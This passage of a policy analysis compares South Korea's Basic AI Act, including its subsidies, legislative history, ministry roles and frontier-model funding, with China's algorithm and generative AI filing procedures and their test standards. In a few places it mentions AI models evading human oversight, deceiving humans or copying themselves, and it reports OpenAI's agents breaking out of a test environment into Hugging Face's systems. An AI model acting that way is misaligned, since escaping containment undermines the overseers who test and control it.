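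Article 17 gives small firms priority in support programmes, Article 18 supports start-ups, and Article 16 offers consulting, training and help with the cost of adopting AI. ITIF objects that large companies do most of the investing and exporting, and that giving priority to small ones could keep Korea from building globally competitive AI firms. The objection has some force for frontier models, because consulting for small firms does not bring Korea closer to a training run on the scale that Article 32 covers.

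The rules that took effect on 21 July 2026 extend the same kind of support. The government approved the revised decree on 14 July, and MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) lists its subjects as public procurement, vulnerable groups, start-ups and research institutes. Shin & Kim describe the details as they stood in the May draft:

- Public bodies must give AI products priority consideration when they buy. A product qualifies if the Korea AI Promotion Association, an industry body with a basis in the Act, confirms that it uses AI, or if MSIT lists it.
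- The state and local governments may pay some or all of the cost of AI services for people who have difficulty using them. The draft included people with disabilities, people over 65, jobseekers, women returning after a career break, and employees of small firms outside the capital region.
- Ministries may ask the manager of the state's venture capital fund to plan investments in AI start-ups.
- Universities and companies may set up AI research institutes with the minister's permission, and the state may support them with research money, infrastructure and administrative help.

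None of these rules adds a safety duty. The association confirms that a product contains AI, not that it is safe.

### How the bill passed

The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) dates the first AI bill to July 2020. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* starts its account with a comprehensive bill from 2021 and says that political uncertainty around the April 2024 general election delayed the process. The newly elected Assembly then took up the subject again. It had eleven AI bills before it by 31 October 2024, according to an opinion submitted that day by four civil society groups, including the Digital Information Committee of the lawyers' association Minbyun. There were nineteen by the time the bills were merged.

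Judging by their titles, the bills that the two parties introduced before the merger were similar. Ahn Cheol-soo and Kim Sung-won of the governing party each sponsored a bill on fostering the AI industry and securing trust, as did Jo Incheol of the opposition Democratic Party. In Korean, Jo's title differs from Ahn's by a single space. This similarity suggests that the Act's broad support did not come from a trade between parties, in which supporters of industry got subsidies, supporters of regulation got duties, and neither could have passed its half alone.

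Jo, an opposition member, also had a local reason to want promotion. He represents a district of Gwangju, which has an AI cluster, and Asia Business Daily's *Jo Incheol* records his hope that the Act would help the city make a "global leap". The city expected the new legal basis for clusters to speed up the second phase of its AI project, according to Asia Business Daily's report on the Gwangju cluster. Given these local benefits, Jo did not need a safety duty in return for his vote.

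The committee stage supports the same reading. In November 2024 the two parties agreed to advance the bill alongside the repeal of an unpopular law on mobile phone subsidies, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill, 'Green Light'*. The responsible committee approved the AI bill unanimously on 26 November. On that day Yoo (2024), in *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval*, still expected models such as ChatGPT and Gemini to fall outside the law's scope. The Act that passed a month later included a duty on frontier developers in Article 32, but this is unlikely to have been a well-known concession if a specialist reporter expected such models to be excluded.

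On 17 December, members of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee disagreed about the Act's scope and copyright in training data, and some objected to a clause on MSIT's investigations that appeared only in the merged bill. The ministry answered that later legislation could deal with such matters, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. Nine days later, the Assembly passed the Act by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*.

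Each side received something, but the evidence for a trade between the parties is weak. It seems more likely that both wanted much the same package and left the difficult parts for later. Article 32 was easy to vote for in December 2024 because the government would decide afterwards how large a model had to be for the duty to apply. The ministry also gave reasons to move quickly, pointing to the EU's new law and the American executive order and saying that a Korean act would remove uncertainty for companies and encourage large investments. The bills' titles are weak evidence, though, because bills with the same title can differ a good deal in their articles. A trade could also have taken place inside each party, but the civil society groups that had been criticising the bills since July had no votes to offer.

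### MSIT as promoter and enforcer

The Act puts the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) in charge of most of the support described above and of the master plan, which the ministry renews every three years. MSIT also writes and enforces the detailed rules for developers. It promised companies active support when it announced the grace period on fines in November 2025.

It is reasonable to have MSIT both promote and regulate AI. The ministry knows the technology and the companies, while a separate regulator would have to hire from a small pool of specialists. Companies may also be more willing to seek advice from a ministry that helps them. But if MSIT ordered the suspension of a Korean model, it would damage an industry it is responsible for growing, and it would have to explain that damage.

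The National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs, does little to balance the Act's emphasis on promotion. More than half of its 13 statutory functions concern promotion, according to a September 2026 Korea JoongAng Daily examination of the state's AI projects. ITIF calls the committee a de facto master regulator, because a ministry must draw up a plan to change a rule when the committee recommends it. JoongAng describes it as an advisory body that cannot compel ministries or spend money on policies of its own. Both descriptions could be right, since a ministry may have to plan a change without being required to make it.

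The Korean AI Safety Institute is also in MSIT's part of government. It opened on 27 November 2024, a month before the Act passed, as a follow-up to the Seoul summit in May, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reports that the government placed it inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body, and planned divisions for safety policy, evaluation and technology. Article 12 gave it a statutory basis. Its tasks are to analyse risks, develop standards and methods for evaluating safety, and cooperate with other countries.

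The Korea AI Safety Institute resembles a laboratory and consultancy more than an inspectorate. Its *AI Safety Assessment* covers severe risks, including models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. These are much more specific than the risk condition in the decree. The institute's *Vision & Mission* also lists helping Korean AI companies with safety as one of its missions. But MSIT holds the power to demand documents and inspect companies, under Article 40. ITIF wants the Assembly to amend Article 12 so that the institute can test models in use and publish its findings, which suggests that ITIF thinks the present text does not give the institute that authority.

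### Spending in 2026

The state's AI budget for 2026 is 9.9 trillion won (about $7.4 billion), three times the amount for 2025. JoongAng reviewed the 533 projects the budget funds and found only two that directly mention harmful effects of AI and set aside money to address them. The Korea Media and Communications Commission runs both. One, with a budget of 278 million won, is a platform where people can report false output, rights violations and criminal misuse. The other, with 1.14 billion won, gathers evidence on social risks. Together they receive about 0.014% of the AI budget.

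An MSIT official replied that the ministry's proposal for 2027 contains a project on countering harmful effects, and that counting projects on AI safety and reliability would add more. The reply concerns next year's budget, whereas the 533 projects are in this year's, but it does identify a weakness in the count. Neither of the two projects is the Korean AI Safety Institute, which exists to study dangers, so the newspaper's criterion must exclude some relevant work. Even a hundred times the amount JoongAng found would be only 1.4% of the budget. Neither project deals with the severe harms of advanced models, so the finding is better evidence of the government's general priorities than of its approach to frontier safety.

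The largest item would be a Korean AI model on a par with the best in the world. MSIT has asked for 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) for it, half of the 9.4 trillion won it wants for AI in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry to inject $3.5 bil. to develop frontier AI model*. If the Assembly approves the 2027 budget in December, the ministry will hold a competition, choose a lead developer perhaps as early as February and start in March, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The state would invest by taking equity, private investors would add money, and the project would concentrate chips, data and researchers in one place. An existing programme for home-grown models, due to select its two final teams in February 2027, would continue separately.

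Bae Kyung-hoon, the minister, explained the reasoning in September 2026, when executives at OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower development. He wrote that adjusting the pace is a very different matter for a country that is catching up and has to create new markets at the same time than for a country in the lead. In his view, a country without a frontier model could fall behind in industry and national security as well as in technology. The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* reports that he also wanted work on safety and trust to keep pace with the technology. His argument would apply to nearly every country except the United States and perhaps China, and if all of them accepted it, only the leaders would slow down.

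### Whether promotion and safety support each other

*Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) reports the official view, which Bae gave in August, that AI succeeds only when industries and ordinary people use it, and that safety and trust matter more as they do. The Act uses promotion to encourage safety in at least one way. Shin & Kim point out that public bodies are to give preference to high-impact AI that has undergone safety verification or an assessment of its effects on basic rights. This gives companies a commercial reason to submit to a check that the law does not strictly require. A Korean frontier developer might also help with safety in a way that foreign ones cannot, because Korean inspectors could reach its staff and computers.

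The purchasing preference is a sensible idea, but it applies to high-impact systems, not the largest models. The July rules may also weaken it. Public bodies must now give priority consideration to AI products in general, so a company can gain an advantage by having the industry association confirm that its product uses AI. An assessment would still give the company a further advantage, but a smaller one than if it were the only way to gain any.

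There is broader evidence that safety is secondary. MSIT describes growth as the Act's main purpose. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양승엽, 2025) places the Act between a European model based on basic rights and an American one based on industry, somewhat closer to the American one. The support measures began when the Act came into force on 22 January 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Implementation of the AI Basic Act*, while the grace period still delays fines. The national ethics principles that the government announced in August 2026 are not binding, and an industry official told Lee that developers would obviously follow them anyway. A social scientist told JoongAng that long-term research on AI's risks struggles for funding because people think it hinders the industry.

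The duty in Article 32 is secondary and surrounded by subsidies, but it is not industrial policy and can still have a real effect. The frontier programme could test how much effect it has. The programme's planned budget is about fifty times Heim and Koessler's estimate of the cost of renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations, so the developer could afford to cross the compute threshold even if most of the money went on other things. A model that matched the best in the world would presumably also count as state-of-the-art. MSIT would then have to judge whether the model met the remaining condition, which concerns risk. If it did, MSIT would be enforcing Article 32 against a company that it had chosen and the state partly owned.

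## China's algorithm registry and model filing procedure

China's filing duties apply to providers of services that the public can use and that have "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", whereas South Korea's safety duty depends largely on how much computation went into a model. The public opinion test appears in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the 2023 rules on synthetic media and the Interim Measures. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, is the main authority for all three.

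### Where the filing trigger comes from

The CAC defined the phrase in its November 2018 rules on security assessments for internet services (English translation in Creemers 2018). The definition covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short videos, live streams and similar services, as well as any other service that gives people a channel for expressing opinions or could incite the public to a particular activity. Providers had to assess such services themselves and report to the authorities before launch, and again if new technology or a rise in users greatly changed a service's influence.

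Creemers notes that these rules put no new limits on what people could post. Companies had to check that they verified users' identities, kept logs and could assist the police. They also had to assess their measures against the risk of "losing control over social mobilization", meaning control over crowds, not machines. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media policy, traces the rules to a fear of shocks from new technologies. The officials were acting in advance to prevent unrest.

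The trigger selects services by influence because the CAC, which became prominent in 2013 through a crackdown on social media, applied its existing test to algorithms and then to generative AI. A weak chatbot open to the public therefore needs a filing, while a far more capable model used only in a company's own laboratory does not. The 2022 rules also require regulators to grade services by their influence on opinion, type of content, number of users, importance of data and interference in users' behaviour. None of these criteria measures whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer.

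Lawyers advise companies to read "public opinion" broadly, although a private conversation with a chatbot is not obviously a channel for it. 王渝伟 and 杨欣如 say in *企业如何正确认识算法备案?* that any service providing information to the public may count.

### The algorithm registry

The 2022 rules cover algorithms that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, filter search results, or dispatch tasks and make decisions. Suppose, for example, that a company in Guangzhou plans a travel app called Harbour. The app has a feed that recommends destinations and a chatbot that uses a language model the company trained itself.

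The feed is the simpler case. Article 24 (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) gives Harbour ten working days after launching the feed to file. The filing must include the company's name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text the company proposes to make public.

Guangzhou's official filing guide sets out the practical steps. The company first registers itself, and once officials have approved its details it describes the algorithm and the product that uses it. It submits four documents:

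- a signed undertaking;
- a statement of how it organises responsibility for the algorithm's safety;
- the self-assessment report;
- the proposed public entry.

The public entry describes the algorithm's basic principles, how it operates, and where and why the company uses it. The state also receives the self-assessment, so it learns more than the public does, though most of its information comes from the company.

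If the documents are complete, the authorities have 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry. If something is missing, they must refuse within the same period and explain why. On this wording, officials check that the documents are complete without judging whether the algorithm is safe, though they can carry out a separate assessment and set a deadline for corrections.

Harbour must then display its filing number and report any change to the filed information within ten working days. If it doesn't file, the authorities can warn it and order it to comply. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they can suspend updates to its information and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine is lower than Korea's, which is 30 million won.

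China's rules on synthetic media, which it calls "deep synthesis", extended the registry in January 2023. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in AGORA, a database of AI laws, include question-and-answer dialogue in their definition of deep synthesis. The registry therefore covered chatbots seven months before the Interim Measures took effect. The rules also require filings from "technical supporters", companies that provide technical support for other companies' services.

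One model can therefore have two entries. Baidu filed its ERNIE model as a service provider for its consumer app and as a technical supporter for its business products, according to Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024. Harbour would file its chatbot as a provider, and would probably have to file again if it sold the technology to a hotel chain. The registry grew quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* (2024) counts 487 new algorithms in the seventh batch.

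### The separate filing for generative AI

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a provider whose service meets the trigger to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm under the 2022 rules. Read literally, the article adds no new filing, but in practice the CAC created a second, much more demanding procedure for generative AI services. A lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later".

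For Harbour's chatbot, the Guangzhou guide describes these steps:

1. The company contacts the provincial CAC office and obtains a filing form.
2. It evaluates the model, prepares the documents and sets up test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the company changes the documents or the model and applies again.
4. The provincial office sends the application to the national CAC.
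5. The national CAC reviews the documents again and carries out its own technical review. It then issues a filing number or makes the company start again.

Besides the form, the company submits its security assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and set of test questions. It also describes how the model works, what data it was trained on and how the company moderates content.

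The company must provide some test accounts with its additional moderation switched on and others with it switched off, so officials can compare what users would see with the model's unfiltered answers. Under Article 32 of the Korean Act, MSIT receives the results of a developer's own safety work, which are much weaker evidence than access to the model.

*China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists what the state learns from the two filings together, including the developer's risk management, data protection, technical documentation, human oversight and content moderation, and its assessments of robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity. A heading such as "risk management" does not show which risks the company examined. People interviewed by Bit Wise said the officials' own tests concentrate on content.

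Harbour could avoid most of this work by using a model that another company has already filed. It would then register its app with the local CAC office and not need to submit a security assessment report. Writing instructions for the model or letting it look up the company's own travel guides would not normally change this, according to *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026), a practical guide for companies published on Mondaq. Substantial retraining could turn the app into an independent model service that needs a full filing. No public rule states how much fine-tuning would trigger that requirement, and the Korean draft notice has a similar gap.

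A company that runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers and offers it to the public also normally needs the full filing. Whether it files or registers, it must display the model's name and the filing or registration number in its app or on the product page.

According to the CAC's announcement, companies have submitted algorithm, deep synthesis and generative AI filings through a single online system since 9 November 2026. This system replaced the old algorithm filing site. The announcement does not mention any change to the review.

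### A filing that works as a licence

The Chinese word for both procedures, *bei'an*, means putting something on record. The Interim Measures mention administrative permits separately, in Article 23, which suggests the drafters did not regard the filing as a permit. But if officials can withhold a filing number until a company changes its model, and the company cannot safely launch without the number, the filing has the effect of a licence.

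Bit Wise contrasts two accounts of whether regulators vet AI models before accepting a filing. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many AI companies merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan writes that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. Zhang's account fits the older algorithm registry, which Bit Wise's sources described as largely a formality. For the generative AI filing, the evidence favours Sheehan's account. The same sources described several rounds of official testing and further fine-tuning, and the Guangzhou guide also allows for repeated attempts.

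A company that does not pass this procedure can always adjust the model and try again, though some may spend a long time doing so. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate. The Chinese technology publication 36Kr counted 305 models in May 2024, of which about 45% had filed, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch.

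Apple announced Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in 2024 and said that the date of its Chinese launch depended on regulators. A Shanghai subsidiary completed the filing about two years later, on 8 July 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *蘋果AI進入大陸有譜？* (2026). That report attributes the filing notice to the industry ministry, but 张 (2026), in *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, confirms that the CAC issued it. It is unclear how much of the two years the filing itself took. Apple still had to finish other steps before launch, so a filing number is necessary but not always sufficient for launch.

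In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against misuse of AI, with missing filings among its first targets. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品* reports that the first stage dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. That total also includes products with weak moderation, missing labels and other faults, so it does not show how many had failed to file. Huawei added a check for generative AI filings to its app store, so an unfiled app can lose access to users even if no court or regulator acts against it. Yin and colleagues think the CAC is most likely to take down an unfiled service if it has many users or produces illegal content.

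The Chinese procedure is stronger than Article 32 in one important way, because authorities can block a public launch in advance, while Article 32 requires no approval. Its legal basis is less clear. *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, a legal paper on the duty to file algorithms, finds that disputes about the legal nature of filing have hindered the system. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, a paper on generative AI filings, recommends requiring authorities to accept documents properly, tell companies what to correct and apply clearer standards of review. Without such duties, a company whose application stalls has few written rules to rely on.

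Practitioners also disagree about the procedure itself:

- **The order of the filings.** Bit Wise says companies usually complete the algorithm filing first and then the generative AI filing. Yin and colleagues divide them by component, so that Harbour's feed would need the first and its chatbot the second. The text of the deep synthesis rules supports Bit Wise, because it covers chatbots.
- **Who starts the process.** Some of Bit Wise's sources said the company applies, and others that it waits for a request from the CAC. In the Guangzhou guide, the company applies.
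- **What provincial offices do.** Some sources told Bit Wise that these offices test models, and others that they only forward documents. Guangzhou's guide includes provincial tests, but other provinces may differ.
- **Who decides on registrations.** The CAC assigns them to local offices, while the Guangzhou guide describes one route for filings and registrations that ends with national review.

Some of these differences may reflect changes over time. Bit Wise's interviews took place between April and June 2024, and the lawyers said the procedure kept changing during that period.

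### How many services have filed

The CAC publishes cumulative totals, usually every two months.

| Date | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the February figures from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The guide on Mondaq gives the April totals. 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives the June totals, and a later 第一财经 report gives those for August. The latest figures are in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

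Companies completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in the whole of 2025. Registrations rose faster, with 224 in September and October alone. The enforcement campaign may have pushed existing apps to register, though companies were also launching more apps.

ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these figures count services, not models or companies. They are even less useful for estimating how many frontier models China has. The 133 services that filed in September and October included three that run on phones and one that simulates human interaction.

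The totals also make it unclear how thorough the reviews can be. The national CAC completed more than two filings a day over those two months, and each could involve documents, tests and several attempts. In 2024, when 190 models had been filed, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up and was considering full review for only the riskier models. The system has since processed over a thousand more services. It might examine each of them carefully, but only if it has many more staff or relies heavily on provincial offices and outside testers.

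### Research, internal use and open weights

Article 2 of the Interim Measures limits them to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public, according to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size without filing it. A company can also give its employees an AI assistant for internal use, although laws on personal data and data security still apply.

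This exemption would cover the kind of testing during which OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Other Chinese laws might apply to such an intrusion, but the filing procedure would not have given officials earlier access to the model.

The line is less clear for services sold to businesses, because the Interim Measures do not define "the public". Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *外资企业大模型落地中国*, describe two readings. Under the narrower reading, a service is not public if it is offered to a few named companies, with controlled access and only for internal use. Under the broader reading, a service may be public if it is a standard product that any business can buy, or if the buyer builds it into its own product for customers. Bit Wise's sources suggested that officials sometimes take the broader view.

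The rules apply to a foreign company that serves users in China, even if it keeps its model abroad. If its service does not meet Chinese requirements, the CAC can have other bodies block it. The Interim Measures do not apply to a Chinese company that serves only foreign users. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch abroad first while waiting for their filing in China.

The Interim Measures do not mention open-weight models. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide a service to the public, "including providing generative AI services through programmable interfaces and other means". A developer that only publishes a model's parameters provides a file, and the people who download it generate the text themselves. The most natural reading is therefore that publication alone does not require a generative AI filing. The CAC could argue otherwise because "other means" is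 vague, but those means must still provide a generative AI service.

The deep synthesis rules are less clear. They require technical supporters to file, and someone who publishes a model for others to build on arguably provides technical support. That reading seems less natural if the developer has no relationship with the model's users. A large developer may file anyway because it also runs a public chatbot, but that filing concerns the chatbot. Anyone else who offers the downloaded model to the Chinese public must file separately, but by then copies may already have spread worldwide.

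A different control on open weights may be emerging through export law. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models and agents. A week later, a social media account run by the state broadcaster announced that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the open-source release and overseas licensing of models, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*. The restrictions were still only a proposal. The commerce ministry said most AI technology could leave the country and it would simplify authorisation for open-source exports. The stated concern was the transfer of technology important to national security, so registration would not necessarily involve testing whether a model is dangerous to its users.

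## What Chinese regulators test before a chatbot is released

To get a filing number for a public chatbot, a provider must submit a security assessment. The Interim Measures require this assessment and list the kinds of output that providers must prevent, but the test questions and pass marks are in a technical standard. The Interim Measures are much less strict on developers than the CAC's original draft, and the differences show which demands the government was willing to drop.

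### How the Interim Measures changed

On 11 April 2023, the CAC published *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated. Companies and lawyers commented on it publicly during the consultation, which closed on 10 May, according to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. The final text followed on 10 July. The table compares the draft with the final version in AGORA.

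| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | Covered, on the usual English reading | Exempt unless the public in mainland China gets a service |
| Security assessment | Before any public service | Only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Provider takes effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
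| Quality of training data | Provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider takes effective measures to increase them |
| Copyright in training data | Data must contain nothing that infringes it | Provider must not infringe others' rights |
| Prohibited output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months | Stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
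| Fine if no other law sets one | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The draft made developers responsible for the result of their work on training data, while the final text mostly requires effort. Nobody can check the truth of every page in a collection of billions, so under the draft a company could have broken the rule just by training a large model.

The change in scope is less clear than it appears in the table. In English, the draft covers research and development whether or not it is meant to serve the public. The Chinese sentence can also mean that the draft covers only those who develop or use generative AI to serve the public. The final text removed this ambiguity with an express exemption.

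The political rules hardly changed between the draft and the final text. Both versions prohibit content that promotes subversion, separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred, and both invoke the "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of public virtues. But the final text dropped a ban on anything that might upset economic or social order. *China Publishes Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Mark, 2023) found the final text more supportive of the technology in tone. The draft had one article on supporting innovation, and the final version added public platforms for training data, shared computing resources and a principle that development and security should get equal emphasis.

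Six other bodies joined the CAC in issuing the final version, including the science and industry ministries and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy. Some of them probably pressed for easier terms, though this is only an inference from their responsibilities. Some of the changes were probably necessary anyway, since no provider can guarantee that a language model's output is true. Still, there is a fairly consistent pattern of industrial policy making the content rules easier to follow without changing their aim. Companies gained freedom in how they trained a model but very little in what it could tell the public about the state.

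### The 31 risks

The tests come from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards. TC260 published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) on 29 February 2024. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as a clear standard for the assessment under Article 17 of the Interim Measures. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025.

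Some companies that have to pass the tests helped write them. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud worked on both documents, alongside universities, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the national computer emergency response team. DeepSeek also worked on the 2025 standard.

Both documents list the same 31 risks, in this order:

| Category | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
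| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism and threats to stability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and obscenity; false and harmful information; other illegal content |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, beliefs, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other |
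| Violations of personal rights | 7 | Physical or mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other |
| Unreliable service in sensitive fields | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content; content that does not help the user |

The political category therefore makes up about a quarter of the list, and only its first three entries deal directly with the authority or image of the state. Others cover obscenity and the promotion of terrorism, which many companies outside China also restrict. The list's last category applies to fields such as medical information, psychological counselling and critical infrastructure.

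The minimum number of test questions is a better guide to what regulators emphasize. A company needs at least 50 questions on each political risk and each type of discrimination, but only 20 on each of the other risks. That comes to 400 questions on politics, 450 on discrimination and 280 on everything else. The whole set must contain at least 2,000 questions, and the company can distribute the other 870 as it likes.

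### Pass marks

Before collecting data from a website or other source, a provider checks a sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", meaning it contains any of the 29 risks in the first four categories, the provider must not use the source. After collection, the provider checks the data again, filters it and then applies the following tests.

| Test | Minimum material | Pass mark |
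|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 random items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | At least 98% |
| Model's answers | 1,000 questions from a set of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a set of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a set of 500 | At most 5% refused |

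The provider must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, update it at least weekly, and update its test questions at least monthly. Under the 2024 document, people, keyword software and a classification model (software that sorts text into categories) must each check 1,000 of the model's answers in separate tests. The 2025 standard combines the two software tests and applies the training-data checks separately to text, images, audio and video.

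The questions that a model should answer cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Without this test, a developer could pass by making the chatbot refuse every question about China. The developer of a specialised model may leave out subjects outside the model's field, but must then train the model to refuse questions about them.

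Suppose the company behind Harbour, the invented travel app, tests its chatbot for the first time. Reviewers find 3,872 of 4,000 training items clean, or 96.8%, and the software check finds 98.4% clean, so the data passes. People accept 931 of the chatbot's 1,000 answers and the software accepts 918, both above the required 900. The chatbot wrongly refuses only 9 of 300 ordinary questions. But it fails the test because it refuses only 279 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 93%, and it needs to refuse 285.

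The company trains the chatbot to be more cautious. It now refuses 291 of the forbidden questions, but also 24 of the ordinary ones, perhaps including some about the history of a tourist site. The maximum is 15, so it fails again. After another round of training, it refuses 286 forbidden questions and 14 ordinary ones, and passes. Much of the work is in this last step, because a crude filter improves one score but worsens the other.

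These marks are not very strict. A model that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time would still reach 900 out of 1,000 in about one in six random draws of questions. The scores also combine all risks. If a set of 2,000 questions contains 50 on subversion, a random half contains about 25, and a model that answered all of them badly would lose only 2.5 percentage points. Officials also test the model, however, and would presumably notice this. The 90% mark applies to the model's output before the provider's filters remove anything, which makes a 10% rate of bad answers easier to tolerate.

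### Whether the standard binds anyone

A company can carry out the assessment itself or hire a testing firm. Under the 2024 document, its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legality must all sign a self-assessment. The assessment report marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable. A company that does not meet a requirement can show that another measure works equally well, or explain how it plans to comply later. Provisions that use the word "should", including the minimum sizes of the keyword list and question sets, do not affect the overall result. The pass marks do affect it, because they use "shall".

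The State Administration for Market Regulation issued the 2025 text as a recommended standard, not a mandatory one. Its main part contains the 5% limit on bad data and the 90% mark for answers, while the other marks are in an appendix "for reference". The Interim Measures refer only to "relevant state provisions", without naming either document. The tests are therefore formally advisory, but a provider of a public chatbot can hardly ignore them, because the officials who decide on its filing use the same document as a reference.

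In a note to its translation of the 2025 standard, CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models so quickly. Some requirements have become looser. Under the 2024 document, providers were to take measures such as suspending a user who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each provider choose the number, but it also adds requirements, such as a keyword filter and safety logs on phones that run a model locally.

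### Weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action

Neither document requires tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, or whether it acts on its own against instructions. The 2024 document comes closest, with general provisions under which providers should be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and should focus on risks such as its use to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no sample size or pass mark for these risks. The provisions are in chapter 4 and the assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, so a company could meet every assessed requirement without addressing them.

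The 2025 standard omits the passage. This may be less of a retreat than it seems, since a separate Chinese document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, deals with such dangers. But the only tests connected with the filing now contain no reference to them.

Some of the 31 risks could apply if read broadly. For example, a recipe for nerve gas endangers people's health, and a tester who saw one would surely mark the answer as unacceptable, but nothing requires the tester to ask for one. The standard also requires several computer security measures, including audits of the software used in development, checks for hidden backdoors in the model, and separation of the training system from the one that serves users. These measures protect the model and its data against outsiders, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment from the inside.

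The tests are also limited by their format. They involve asking a model a question and judging its answer, which would reveal little about an agent that uses software tools over many hours.

### Labels and enforcement

Much of the published enforcement concerns content after release, especially unlabelled AI content. According to China Daily's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), rules in force since September 2025 require AI content to carry visible labels for viewers and hidden metadata that helps the authorities trace who is responsible.

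In February 2026, regulators announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). The violations included invented stories and impersonations of public figures. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, calls this the first major enforcement action disclosed since labelling became mandatory. For comparison, people in China produced more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, according to China Daily.

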